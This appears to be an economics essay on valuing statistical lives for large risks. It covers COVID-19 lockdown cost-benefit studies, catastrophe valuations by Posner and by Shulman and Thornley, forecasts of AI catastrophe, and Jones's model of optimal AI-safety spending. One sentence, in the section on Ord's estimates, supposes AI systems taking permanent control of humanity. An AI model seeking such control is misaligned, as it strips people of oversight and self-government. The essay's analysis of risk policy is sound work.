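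The model may also be right that people would spend nearly everything they have. Hammitt cites a 2018 survey in which Mark Shrime and colleagues asked people to imagine having a fatal disease and to choose between treatments with different chances of cure and of avoiding bankruptcy. On average, they valued a higher chance of cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of avoiding bankruptcy. An expert questioned for *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) gave payments that were proportional to the risk, within a factor of two, for risks from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The median VSL was $20 million, which implies a payment of at least $500,000 to avoid the largest risk. Both sets of answers are hypothetical, and the expert may have just multiplied each risk by a fixed value.

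A large payment can also create new dangers, because poorer people tend to die younger. Viscusi estimated that people spend about a tenth of each extra dollar on reducing their risk of death. Giving up a dollar to reduce one risk would therefore raise other risks by about a tenth of that reduction. The increase would probably be larger if the payment made somebody poor.

### Paying over a lifetime

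The worked example requires the person to pay out of a single year's consumption. Suppose instead that the danger occurs once, that survivors live another 40 years, and that they can spread the payment evenly over those years without interest. Letting each year contribute 5.5 − 1/c to utility keeps the VSL at 180 years of consumption. The total payment is then:

180p / (1 + 4.5p)

The person would now pay 1.72 years of consumption to remove a 1 percent risk, close to the 1.8 years on the straight line. To remove a 10 percent risk, they would pay 12.4 years of consumption, up from 0.95 years before. The compensation they would need for an added risk of 0.5 percent falls from about 9.5 years of consumption to 0.93 years. To accept an added risk of 10 percent, they would need their consumption doubled for all 40 years, and no sum would be enough for an added risk above about 18 percent.

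Few people could borrow this much against their future income. Hammitt puts the median wealth of American households at about $95,000, or $30,000 excluding their homes, which is much less than a lifetime's earnings. Spreading the cost over time also works only for a danger that occurs once. People who want protection from air pollution have to pay again every year, so the single-year results fit their situation better.

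### The range in which multiplication is safe

Regulators usually deal with risks of 1 in 10,000 or less, and at that size it is safe to multiply the risk by a constant VSL. In the worked example, the resulting estimates of both the payment and the compensation are off by less than 2 percent, even when all the money comes from one year.

At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the straight-line estimate, which multiplies the VSL by the risk, is 18 percent too high for payments and 18 percent too low for compensation. Those errors are still small compared with the differences between credible estimates of the VSL, which vary several-fold. At 1 in 100, the straight-line estimate is almost three times what a person would pay from one year's consumption, but only about 5 percent too high if they can spread the cost over 40 years. An analyst valuing a risk that large therefore needs to know over what period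 people would pay.

These limits apply to the risk per person, so a policy can prevent many deaths and still be within them. EPA expected its soot standard to prevent 4,500 deaths in 2032, or about 1 for every 75,000 Americans. But small risks can add up when each is analyzed separately. The person in the example would pay 15.3 percent of a year's consumption to remove one risk of 1 in 1,000. Valuing ten such risks this way would mean assuming that the person could pay 153 percent.

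Some COVID-19 models involve changes in risk that are too large for an unadjusted VSL. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* adjusts the VSL because the risk of death in its model changes by almost 1 in 100 in a single year.

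## What the COVID-19 lockdown analyses did with the method

Economists began putting dollar values on social distancing in March 2020, when most American restrictions were days old. They followed the same steps as EPA's analysis of soot, but for a much larger risk. The soot standard would lower the average American's annual risk of death by about 1 in 75,000, while an uncontrolled epidemic could have raised it by about 1 in 150.

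Greenstone and Nigam (2020), in *Does Social Distancing Matter?*, started from an Imperial College London simulation in which as many as 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody tried to control the virus. They projected that three to four months of moderate distancing would save about 1.7 million lives by October 1, including 630,000 people who would survive because intensive care units would not run out of room. Using a VSL that varied by age, they valued the benefit at about $8 trillion, or $60,000 per household, with about 90 percent of it going to people aged 50 or older. They did not estimate what distancing would cost.

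Linda Thunström and colleagues estimated both the benefits and the costs of social distancing. In their model, each infected person at first infects 2.4 others. Distancing reduces contacts by 38 percent, which lowers the number of Americans who catch the virus from 287 million to 188 million. The death rate is 0.5 percent while hospitals have capacity and 1.5 percent for cases beyond it. With distancing, the epidemic never exceeds hospital capacity. Distancing therefore saves 1.24 million lives, worth $12.4 trillion at a VSL of $10 million.

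To estimate the cost of distancing, they used a Goldman Sachs forecast that output would fall by 6.2 percent in 2020 with distancing, and assumed a fall of 2 percent without it. They assumed that the economy would never fully catch up, and added up 30 years of lost output at a discount rate of 3 percent. The losses came to $13.7 trillion with distancing and $6.5 trillion without it, so distancing cost $7.2 trillion, leaving a net benefit of about $5.2 trillion.

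This result depends on the assumption about hospitals. If the death rate had been 0.5 percent for everyone, 99 million fewer infections would have saved only about 500,000 lives. At $10 million each, those lives would have been worth about $5 trillion, less than the cost of distancing.

### The age of the victims

The $10 million VSL is based mainly on people of working age, but 81 percent of the Americans who had died of COVID-19 by the end of May 2020 were 65 or older, and a third were at least 85. *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?* (Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren, 2020) recalculated the benefits in both studies using different assumptions about age. Shogren had also worked on the Thunström study.

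"Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?" values prevented deaths in three ways. The first applies the U.S. health department's VSL, $10.63 million in 2019 dollars, to everyone. The second converts that VSL into about $455,000 per discounted year of life, which values preventing the death of someone aged 85 or older at $2 million. The third uses a VSL that rises until middle age and then falls, a pattern that Aldy and Viscusi reported in 2008 for workers.

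| How the VSL varies with age | Average per COVID-19 death | Benefit, Thunström model | Benefit minus cost, Thunström model | Benefit, Greenstone and Nigam model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every age | $10.63 million | $13.2 trillion | $6.0 trillion | $18.7 trillion |
| In proportion to discounted life-years | $4.47 million | $5.5 trillion | −$1.7 trillion | $7.9 trillion |
| Rises, then falls after middle age | $8.31 million | $10.3 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $14.6 trillion |

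In the Thunström model, the benefits of social distancing exceed its costs if the average VSL is above about $5.85 million, so the choice between valuing life-years and using a single VSL determines the result. Greenstone and Nigam's estimate is almost the same as the life-year figure because their VSL falls steeply in old age, although they didn't value life-years at a constant rate.

The figures in the bottom row are the least certain. Aldy and Viscusi's data stop at age 62, so Robinson and colleagues gave everyone older the same value as a 62-year-old, $8.15 million. The value used for about four fifths of the deaths is therefore assumed. The $8.31 million average also includes a correction for workers' birth year, since later generations earn more over their lives. Without it, the same wage data give an average of $4.18 million, which would turn the $3.1 trillion gain into a loss of about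 $2 trillion.

Many victims were already ill and might have died sooner than other people their age, but this seems to reduce the estimate of years of life lost only slightly. One study of victims' other illnesses implies that they lost an average of about 13 years of life, compared with 14 if they had been typical for their age.

### Allowing for the size of the risk

Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the largest early estimate. He assumed that 7.2 million Americans might die and that each would lose 50 years of life, and valued the loss at $65 trillion, about three times the country's annual output. Econlib's *End the Lockdowns Now* argues that the VSL fails as a concept when a million lives are at stake. Its author, an economist who had taught the VSL to students, came to this view only after reading Zingales's estimate.

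Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, tried to repair the calculation. They asked what share of one year's consumption people should be willing to give up to avoid all the deaths from the pandemic. They began with a straight-line estimate:

share of consumption = added risk of death × value of a year of life × years lost per victim

This calculation values a year of life in years of consumption. EPA's VSL of $7.4 million, spread over the 40 years a typical 40-year-old had left, is $185,000 a year, about six times what the average American consumed in 2006. Victims lost an average of 14.5 years of life. If the pandemic killed 0.44 percent of the population, the lost years would be worth 0.0044 × 6 × 14.5, or about 38 percent of a year's consumption per person. At the Imperial College rate of 0.81 percent, they would be worth 70 percent.

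Hall and colleagues then allowed for the income effect. Their utility function has the same shape as the one in the earlier worked example, and it turns a straight-line share A into A / (1 + A). This lowers the 38 percent to 28 percent and the 70 percent to 41 percent.

These percentages are shares of consumption, although Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, describes the 28 percent as a share of GDP. Americans were consuming $14.7 trillion a year at the end of 2019, so a 28 percent sacrifice would be about $4.1 trillion, or roughly a fifth of GDP. If people spread the loss over several years, for example by cutting investment, the sacrifice would be between 28 and 38 percent.

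Hall and colleagues also imagine a planner who adds up everyone's utility, instead of adding up what each person would pay. The planner reduces everyone's consumption by the same percentage, including that of young people who face almost no danger. At the higher death rate, avoiding all the deaths of people under 50 would be worth 6 percent of a year's consumption, while avoiding the deaths at every age would be worth 41 percent. A 25-year-old asked about their own risk would offer far less than 41 percent.

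Other economists used similar values to find the best length and strictness of a lockdown. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* compares the values per death in years of consumption. The EPA's figure is 240 years. Hall and colleagues' figure is 51 after adjusting for the size of the risk, and Fernando Alvarez and colleagues used 30 in their lockdown model.

The figure of 51 years of consumption is an average over the whole 41 percent sacrifice, so it suits a choice between suffering the entire pandemic and avoiding it. If consumption is still near normal and a policy would prevent only a few of the deaths, the straight-line value of 6 × 14.5, or 87 years of consumption, fits better. Hammitt similarly notes that decisions such as opening schools may change the risk too little to need a correction for size.

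### Reasons to go lower or higher

In 2020, Hammitt considered whether a VSL of $10 million was too high for COVID-19. He gave the size of the risk, the age of the victims and the loss of income as reasons to think so. The size of the risk matters more because the risk was spread unevenly. If all 2.2 million projected deaths had been among the 54 million Americans aged 65 or older, their average risk would have been about 4 in 100. At that level, people would be close to the limit of what they could pay to avoid it.

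Life-cycle models predict a larger fall in the VSL with age than surveys usually find. In the models that Hammitt reviewed, a 40-year-old has a VSL between about 2 and 12 times that of a 75-year-old. Only 14 of 26 survey estimates showed a lower VSL for people aged 65 and over, usually by 20 to 35 percent. The surveys therefore provide little support for the life-year method, which cuts the average value of a COVID-19 death by 58 percent.

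Lost income probably affects the VSL less. A person who loses a few months' pay still expects to earn and spend normally for years afterwards, and most of what they would lose by dying lies in those years. Governments can also borrow to spread the cost. A long recession would lower the VSL more because people would be poorer in those later years too.

People's dread of the virus is a reason to use a higher value. In 2003, during the SARS epidemic, Jin-Tan Liu and colleagues asked about 1,500 people in Taiwan what they would pay for a vaccine against it. The answers implied a VSL of $3 million to $12 million. A survey there two years earlier had found $1.5 million to $2.2 million for fatal lung diseases from air pollution. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of dread, because the amount people would pay for the vaccine rose less than in proportion to the reduction in risk, which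 inflates the VSL for small reductions. Hammitt also wonders whether answers given during an epidemic reflect considered judgment or panic.

Early in the pandemic, nobody knew how deadly the virus was, and people tend to dislike risks with unknown probabilities. Viscusi and colleagues tested this in 1991 by describing a town where pollution gave residents either a 110 or a 240 in 1 million chance of nerve disease. On average, people considered this as bad as a known chance of 191 in 1 million, which is 9 percent above the midpoint of 175. An adjustment of that size would hardly change the results for distancing. The number of people dying at once doesn't clearly justify a higher value either. In 19 studies of choices between risks to many lives, people almost always preferred the more catastrophic option when the expected number of deaths was the same.

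Colmer (2020), in *What is the meaning of (statistical) life?*, concludes that the published estimates probably understate the benefits of COVID-19 measures by an unknown amount. He questions how helpful the usual valuations can be in such a crisis. His doubt weakens precise claims about net benefits more than it weakens the case for distancing. Doubling the VSL would strengthen the Thunström result, while halving the VSL would reverse it.

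### Whether the valuation is neutral

Mark Silverman, an economist at Franklin & Marshall College, objects to justifying pandemic policy by cost-benefit analysis, even when the analysis favors saving lives. In *The "Value of a Statistical Life"*, he argues that the method assumes only individuals' market choices can determine what something is worth, and is therefore not neutral.

His example is the "essential" workers of 2020, who had few other jobs to go to and little public support. They accepted growing danger for little or no extra pay. Unemployment is an old problem in wage studies, and the recession made it worse. The $10 million figure came from wages before the pandemic, so the recession did not affect it, but the workers who earned those wages also had unequal bargaining power.

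Silverman also argues that markets shape people's preferences as well as revealing them. Even if workers' wages suggest that the VSL falls after middle age, citizens may decide together to spend more on protecting old people. A policy could therefore be right despite failing the cost-benefit test, or wrong despite passing it.

He is right that adding up individual payments is a moral choice, and the dispute over age shows how much can depend on it. A legislature that rejected the VSL would still have to decide how much schooling, work and social contact to give up for each death prevented. It could do so without a dollar value, but it would need the same forecasts of deaths and losses.

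### Orders and voluntary caution

The early studies compared distancing with an epidemic in which people kept meeting as usual, but many people would have stayed home without being told to. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to count visits to more than 2 million American businesses, and compared neighboring places with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, but legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. A Cato Institute paper also concludes that voluntary distancing affected both the spread of the virus and the economy much more than policy did. It adds that the restrictions took away liberties, a loss that GDP does not include.

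These findings imply that official orders had smaller costs and benefits than distancing as a whole. According to Jones, reduced activity cost the United States nearly 4 percent of GDP, or roughly $850 billion. If orders caused 7/60 of that loss, they cost about $100 billion. At $10.63 million per death, they would pass a cost-benefit test if they prevented about 9,000 deaths. At $4.47 million, they would have to prevent about 22,000. These estimates are rough because shop visits are not the same as output, and orders in one place may have frightened people in another.

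Estimates of the deaths prevented vary far more than this. In one model fitted to American data, people's efforts to protect themselves reduced deaths by July 1, 2020 from 1.9 million to 564,000. Official restrictions and concern for others together reduced them further, to the 129,000 who actually died. Even a small part of that last reduction would justify the orders at either value. But in 2023, Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke pooled studies of the first wave and estimated that stricter lockdowns had reduced deaths by about 3 percent compared with lighter restrictions, or about 4,000 deaths in the United States. That would be too few to justify the orders at either value.

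The two estimates measure somewhat different things. The model's estimate includes the effect of people's concern for others along with that of the restrictions, while the pooled estimate leaves out anything the lighter restrictions achieved. Still, the estimates differ so much that a judgment of the orders depends much more on the number of deaths prevented than on the VSL.

Economists who tried to value the orders have also disagreed. One analysis valued deaths by lost production instead of the VSL and still estimated benefits of $440 billion to $1.05 trillion by August 4, 2020. This lowers the estimate because, as *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* points out, lost earnings leave out the victims' own loss. In a theoretical model, by contrast, recessions shorten lives and lower the VSL, and this harm can exceed the direct harm from the disease. Young people bear most of the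 harm from the recession, so orders that cause one are worthwhile only if the disease would otherwise kill enough people.

The early estimates also left out costs that don't appear in a year's output. Thunström and her coauthor Stephen Newbold wrote in December 2020 that the effects of school closures on children's learning and wellbeing were still largely unknown (*Is physical distancing worth it, given its tremendous costs to the economy?*, Cambridge University Press). If each of the 41 million Americans aged 5 to 14 lost $10,000 in lifetime earnings, the total would be $410 billion, about four times the rough estimate of lost output above. Some of that loss would have happened without orders, since frightened parents and sick teachers would have kept many children at home.

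### A risk to everyone at once

An analyst valuing a guard rail can treat people's incomes and behavior as fixed. In a pandemic, people respond to the danger, and their response changes the number of deaths and the size of the economy. The deaths an analyst attributes to a policy therefore depend on a guess about what people would have done without it. No larger group of taxpayers can share the cost either, so the income effect applies to the whole country, although borrowing can postpone some of the cost.

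The amount people would pay to escape such a danger is also a poor guide to how much they should spend on a particular response. Jones sees little reason to think the 4 percent of GDP the United States lost was the right amount. Spending more would not necessarily have saved more lives. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones found that New York City, Lombardy, Madrid and the United Kingdom had high death rates and large economic losses, probably because of bad luck and policy mistakes.

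Thunström and colleagues compared a single package of measures with doing nothing, so they could not tell whether another policy would have worked better. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* later compared distancing with one alternative, testing people and having those infected isolate themselves. If testing could prevent the same deaths for $1 trillion, paying $7.2 trillion for distancing would waste $6.2 trillion, whatever the VSL.

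## Multiplying the value by expected deaths from an AI catastrophe

If an event would kill 183 million Americans, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it amounts to 183,000 expected deaths. At $7 million per death, removing that chance would be worth almost $1.3 trillion. Several writers have used this arithmetic to argue that governments should spend far more to prevent disasters that could kill much of humanity, including disasters caused by AI.

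Richard Posner, an American judge and law professor, made similar calculations in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Parson (2007) reviewed them in *The Big One*. Posner put the cost of a collision with a ten-kilometer asteroid at $600 trillion. He counted 6 billion deaths, doubled that to account for descendants who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000. For a two-kilometer asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million per death, for a total of $3 quadrillion. By these figures, human extinction would cost a fifth as much as the smaller disaster.

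This odd result arises because Posner greatly reduced the value of a life for risks below one in a million. Parson finds Posner's arguments for doing so unpersuasive, and the reduction conflicts with near-proportionality.

Posner's conclusion about asteroids holds despite the mistake. He gave the smaller collision an annual probability of 1 in 250,000, which makes the expected loss $12 billion a year, according to Insurance Journal (2017). Spending on the danger was about $4 million a year when he wrote. Even if each life were valued at a hundredth as much, the expected loss would be thirty times the spending. But as Parson points out, a large expected loss does not show how much to spend. If no available measure can make the disaster less likely, the right amount is zero.

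Posner's calculation for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory was much more sensitive to its assumptions. Physicists had considered a remote possibility that the collisions would start a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. Posner assumed that the collider's benefits exceeded its costs by $400 million. At an annual probability of 1 in 10 million, the expected loss came to about $500 million over ten years, so the collider failed the cost-benefit test. Parson notes that with another team's upper limit of 1 in 500 million, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider passes.

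Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they were decades of research away. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, also used asteroids as his example. He argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal because of all the people who might live in the future. He added that even if humanity died out within a generation, ordinary VSLs would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defense (quoted in RealClearScience, *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?*, 2020).

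### The $400 billion package

In their 2025 chapter *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method to AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war by asking whether the US government should fund a ten-year package of precautions against all three. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the package would lower the chance of one during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

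They expect the world to have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035. If everyone is equally exposed, a global catastrophe would therefore give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. The rest is multiplication, with slight rounding:

- 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 = a reduction of 0.055 percentage points in each American's risk of death
- 0.055 percent × 330 million Americans = 181,500 expected deaths avoided
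- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The last step discounts the benefit by 7 percent a year for ten years. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and 7 percent was the higher of the two discount rates the White House told agencies to use. They also assume the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. Even so, the benefit exceeds their cost figure of $400 billion by about 60 percent.

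The $400 billion is itself rounded up from a list that adds up to $319.6 billion:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, from the 2023 federal budget request | $176.4 billion |
| A national network to detect new pathogens in wastewater and waterways | $122.4 billion |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
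| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |

AI makes up about 3 percent of the cost and biological threats 94 percent, so the comparison of $646 billion with $400 billion is mostly a test of spending on pandemics.

Although the totals are enormous, the change in each person's risk is small. A reduction of 0.055 percentage points over a decade is about 1 in 18,000 a year, and the package costs about $1,200 per American. For changes this small, the income effect barely matters and a constant VSL is a good approximation. Unusually, though, the deaths would happen together. The figure of 181,500 expected deaths comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing more than half the population, and whether such deaths can simply be added up is a separate dispute.

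### Why future generations are left out

Shulman and Thornley count only the deaths of people living at the time of the catastrophe. Many arguments for preventing extinction rely on longtermism, which here means giving great moral weight to people who might live in the distant future. Shulman and Thornley avoid using such arguments to guide governments for two reasons. Many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The arguments also imply that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not tolerate that.

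In an example from RealClearScience, every present and future human life is worth only $50,000, yet extinction would cost $150 quintillion, and preventing a cataclysmic asteroid strike would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the value of the world economy. That annual sum implies a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction each year, which is far too high for asteroids, since one large enough to kill nearly everyone arrives only every 50 to 100 million years. But even a 1 in 100 million chance would justify spending $1.5 trillion a year.

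The package's benefits exceed its cost even without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 percent of the American years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were already alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion. Cost-benefit analysis can also include citizens' concern for later generations, measured by what they would pay to act on it. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors might rebuild civilization.

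### Which input matters most

The estimate that Americans face about a 1 percent risk over ten years is based on figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 percent, which leaves a risk of 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade if it stays constant. Multiplying by 5/9 and allowing for people who die of other causes first gives about 1 percent, roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

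More than half of this risk comes from AI. Ord's 10 percent combines a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 percent chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Such a catastrophe might not kill 5 billion people, because AI systems could take permanent control but leave most people alive. The loss could still be terrible, but there would be few deaths to multiply by the VSL. Conversely, a pandemic could kill 5 billion people without permanently ending civilization.

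The 1 percent figure doesn't affect the calculated benefits. It only makes the assumed reduction look modest, since going from 1.85 to 1.75 percent removes about an eighteenth of the risk. If the true risk were 0.2 percent, the package would have to remove half of it to achieve the same benefit.

The assumed reduction of 0.1 points has little support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and suggest the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but is not evidence for it. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, which would raise the benefit to more than $3 trillion.

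The table below shows how far each input could change, with the others held constant, before the benefit fell to $400 billion.

| Input | Main calculation | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of a catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 0.062 percentage points |
| VSL | $7 million | $4.3 million |
| Discount rate | 7 percent a year | 12 percent a year |

The discount rate matters least. Lowering it to 3 percent raises the benefit to $945 billion, and no agency uses a rate as high as 12 percent.

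The choice of VSL matters more, since the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation now uses would give a benefit of $1.3 trillion, while the $565,000 estimated from soldiers' re-enlistment choices would give only $52 billion. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the value should if anything be higher than for traffic deaths, because dying in a nuclear winter or a pandemic is more unpleasant. They cite official support for placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths, although the evidence for such a premium is mixed.

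They also try a value of $100,000 for each year of life in good health, which they get by updating a threshold often used for medical treatments. The benefit is then $412 billion, and the package only just passes. At the older threshold of $50,000 it would fail, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

The conclusion depends most on how much the package would reduce the risk. The benefit is proportional to both this reduction and the VSL, but the reduction is far less certain. Credible VSLs differ by a factor of about 25. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* very roughly estimates that lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percent would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year, figures that differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Some precautions might have no effect or even increase the risk.

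The AI part needs to achieve much less than the package as a whole. By Shulman and Thornley's method, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies a ten-year AI risk more than 600 times as large as that. The biological measures cost thirty times as much and would need a reduction thirty times as large, but they could also be justified by making pandemics like COVID-19 less likely. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

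This is a reason to test each precaution separately. A package can pass because one cheap part provides most of the benefit, even if the other parts aren't worth their cost. The test also doesn't identify the best amount to spend, which Jones's model is meant to estimate.

### Using forecasters' probabilities

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* instead uses probabilities from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, a much lower threshold than 5 billion deaths. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause one by 2050 at 0.73 percent, and the median expert put it at 5 percent.

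Suppose a precaution reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by a hundredth, from the superforecasters' estimate of 0.73 percent to about 0.723 percent. The United States may have about 375 million people by 2050, and 10 percent of them would die in the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe. The precaution therefore prevents about 2,700 expected deaths. At $7 million per death, preventing them is worth $19 billion in 2050, or $8.4 billion after discounting by 3 percent a year for 28 years. Spread evenly over those years, this would be about $300 million a year. Ord estimated that the whole world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020.

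The post calls its analysis unsophisticated and its workings unchecked, but the $8.4 billion figure is easy to reproduce. It is also a low estimate, given the forecasts. It assumes that every catastrophe kills exactly 10 percent of people, although the superforecasters gave a 0.03 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2050. Counting everyone's death in that case would raise the value to about $11.5 billion. The calculation also places every death in 2050, which maximizes the discount.

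The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a more recent survey, from May and June 2026, that used the same threshold of 10 percent of humanity. The median expert gave a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The median was 5 percent if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

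The table applies the same method to each forecast, but discounts the 2026 values over 24 years instead of 28. The last column shows what share of the risk a $10 billion program would have to remove to pass a cost-benefit test.

| Forecast | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | Value of removing a hundredth of the risk | Share of the risk that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.73% | $8.4 billion | 1.2% |
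| Experts, 2022 | 5% | $58 billion | 0.17% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 1% | $13 billion | 0.8% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 5% | $65 billion | 0.15% |

With the current VSL of $14.2 million, all the dollar values would double and the required shares would halve.

A single figure for 2026 requires a guess about how likely rapid progress is. *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the institute's expert panel, reports that the average expert in 2025 expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had come closest to what happened. That is a prediction about opinions, but if we treat it as the probability of rapid progress and use the slow-progress forecast for every other outcome, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1.9 percent, and removing a hundredth of it is worth $25 billion. This is three times the original estimate, mostly because the probability is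 higher and slightly because the wait is shorter.

We can't use past accuracy to decide whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 169 participants' forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Skill at such questions may also be little help in predicting an event that has never happened.

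Other groups disagree even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes discussions in 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, while the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. A precaution that removed the same share of the risk in both cases would be worth about 170 times as much by the first estimate as by the second.

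But the share of the risk that a program is expected to remove may not be the same, because people who think a catastrophe is likely often also think it is hard to prevent. A skeptic might expect a program to remove a fifth of a 0.12 percent risk, while a pessimist might expect it to remove a thousandth of a 20 percent risk. The reductions would be 0.024 and 0.02 percentage points, so the two would value the program almost equally.

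## A model of how much to spend on reducing AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tries to estimate the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American GDP per person (about $85,000). But the $100,000 covers the rest of a person's life, while GDP is a yearly figure. If the danger comes once in the next twenty years, people could spread the payment over that time at $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP. Jones finds this less surprising after a pandemic that cost the country nearly 4 percent of GDP.

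This sum is the most people would pay to eliminate the risk. That option isn't available, so Jones builds a model in which spending removes only part of the risk.

### Dividing income between consumption and safety

A typical person divides their income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period that Jones sets at ten years, AI either kills everyone or becomes safe. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make this as large as possible:

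u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

u(c) is the utility of consumption during the period, V is the utility of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts V. The person cares only about their own survival and gives no weight to future generations.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much utility in lost consumption as it adds in safety. Jones rearranges this condition to give the share of income, s, that the person should spend:

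s / (1 − s) = elasticity × remaining risk × value of remaining life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by the $56,000 the average American consumed in 2023. With a risk of 1 percent and an elasticity of 0.01, which Jones considers a plausible minimum, the right side is 1.8 percent.

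For a fuller answer, he has to make an assumption about how the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5 percent. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, leaving a total risk of 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent.

Jones also reduces the value of remaining life to about 122 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40 when the danger arrives, and because he discounts the future by 1 percent a year. The utility function has the same shape as in the earlier worked example on large risks. With these numbers, the condition for the best share becomes:

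2¹⁰ˢ = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The left side grows with spending because each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones calculates the value of the safety that the first dollar buys as 4.23. The last term shrinks as people give up more consumption, because each remaining dollar matters more to them. The two sides are equal when s is 15.8 percent.

| Assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
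|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Like Hall and colleagues' pandemic figures, these are really shares of consumption, because the model has no investment or other uses of GDP.

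The model handles large risks better than plain multiplication does. Its term for money becoming scarcer as more is spent lowers the best share to spend from 21 percent to 15.8 percent at a 1 percent risk, and from 54 percent to 40 percent at a 10 percent risk. Diminishing returns to safety spending also slow the rise in the best share as the risk grows, so doubling the risk from 1 to 2 percent raises the share by less than half.

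### When the best amount is zero

Before anyone has spent anything, s is zero and the left side of the equation is 1. Spending is worthwhile only if the number on the right is larger than 1, meaning that the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones gives an approximate version of this test. Nothing should be spent if:

share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates × years in the period × value of removing that risk < 1

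In the baseline, the removable risk is 0.5 percent, and removing it is worth about 0.6 years of consumption. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If money were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if people could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if the risk without spending were 0.1 percent.

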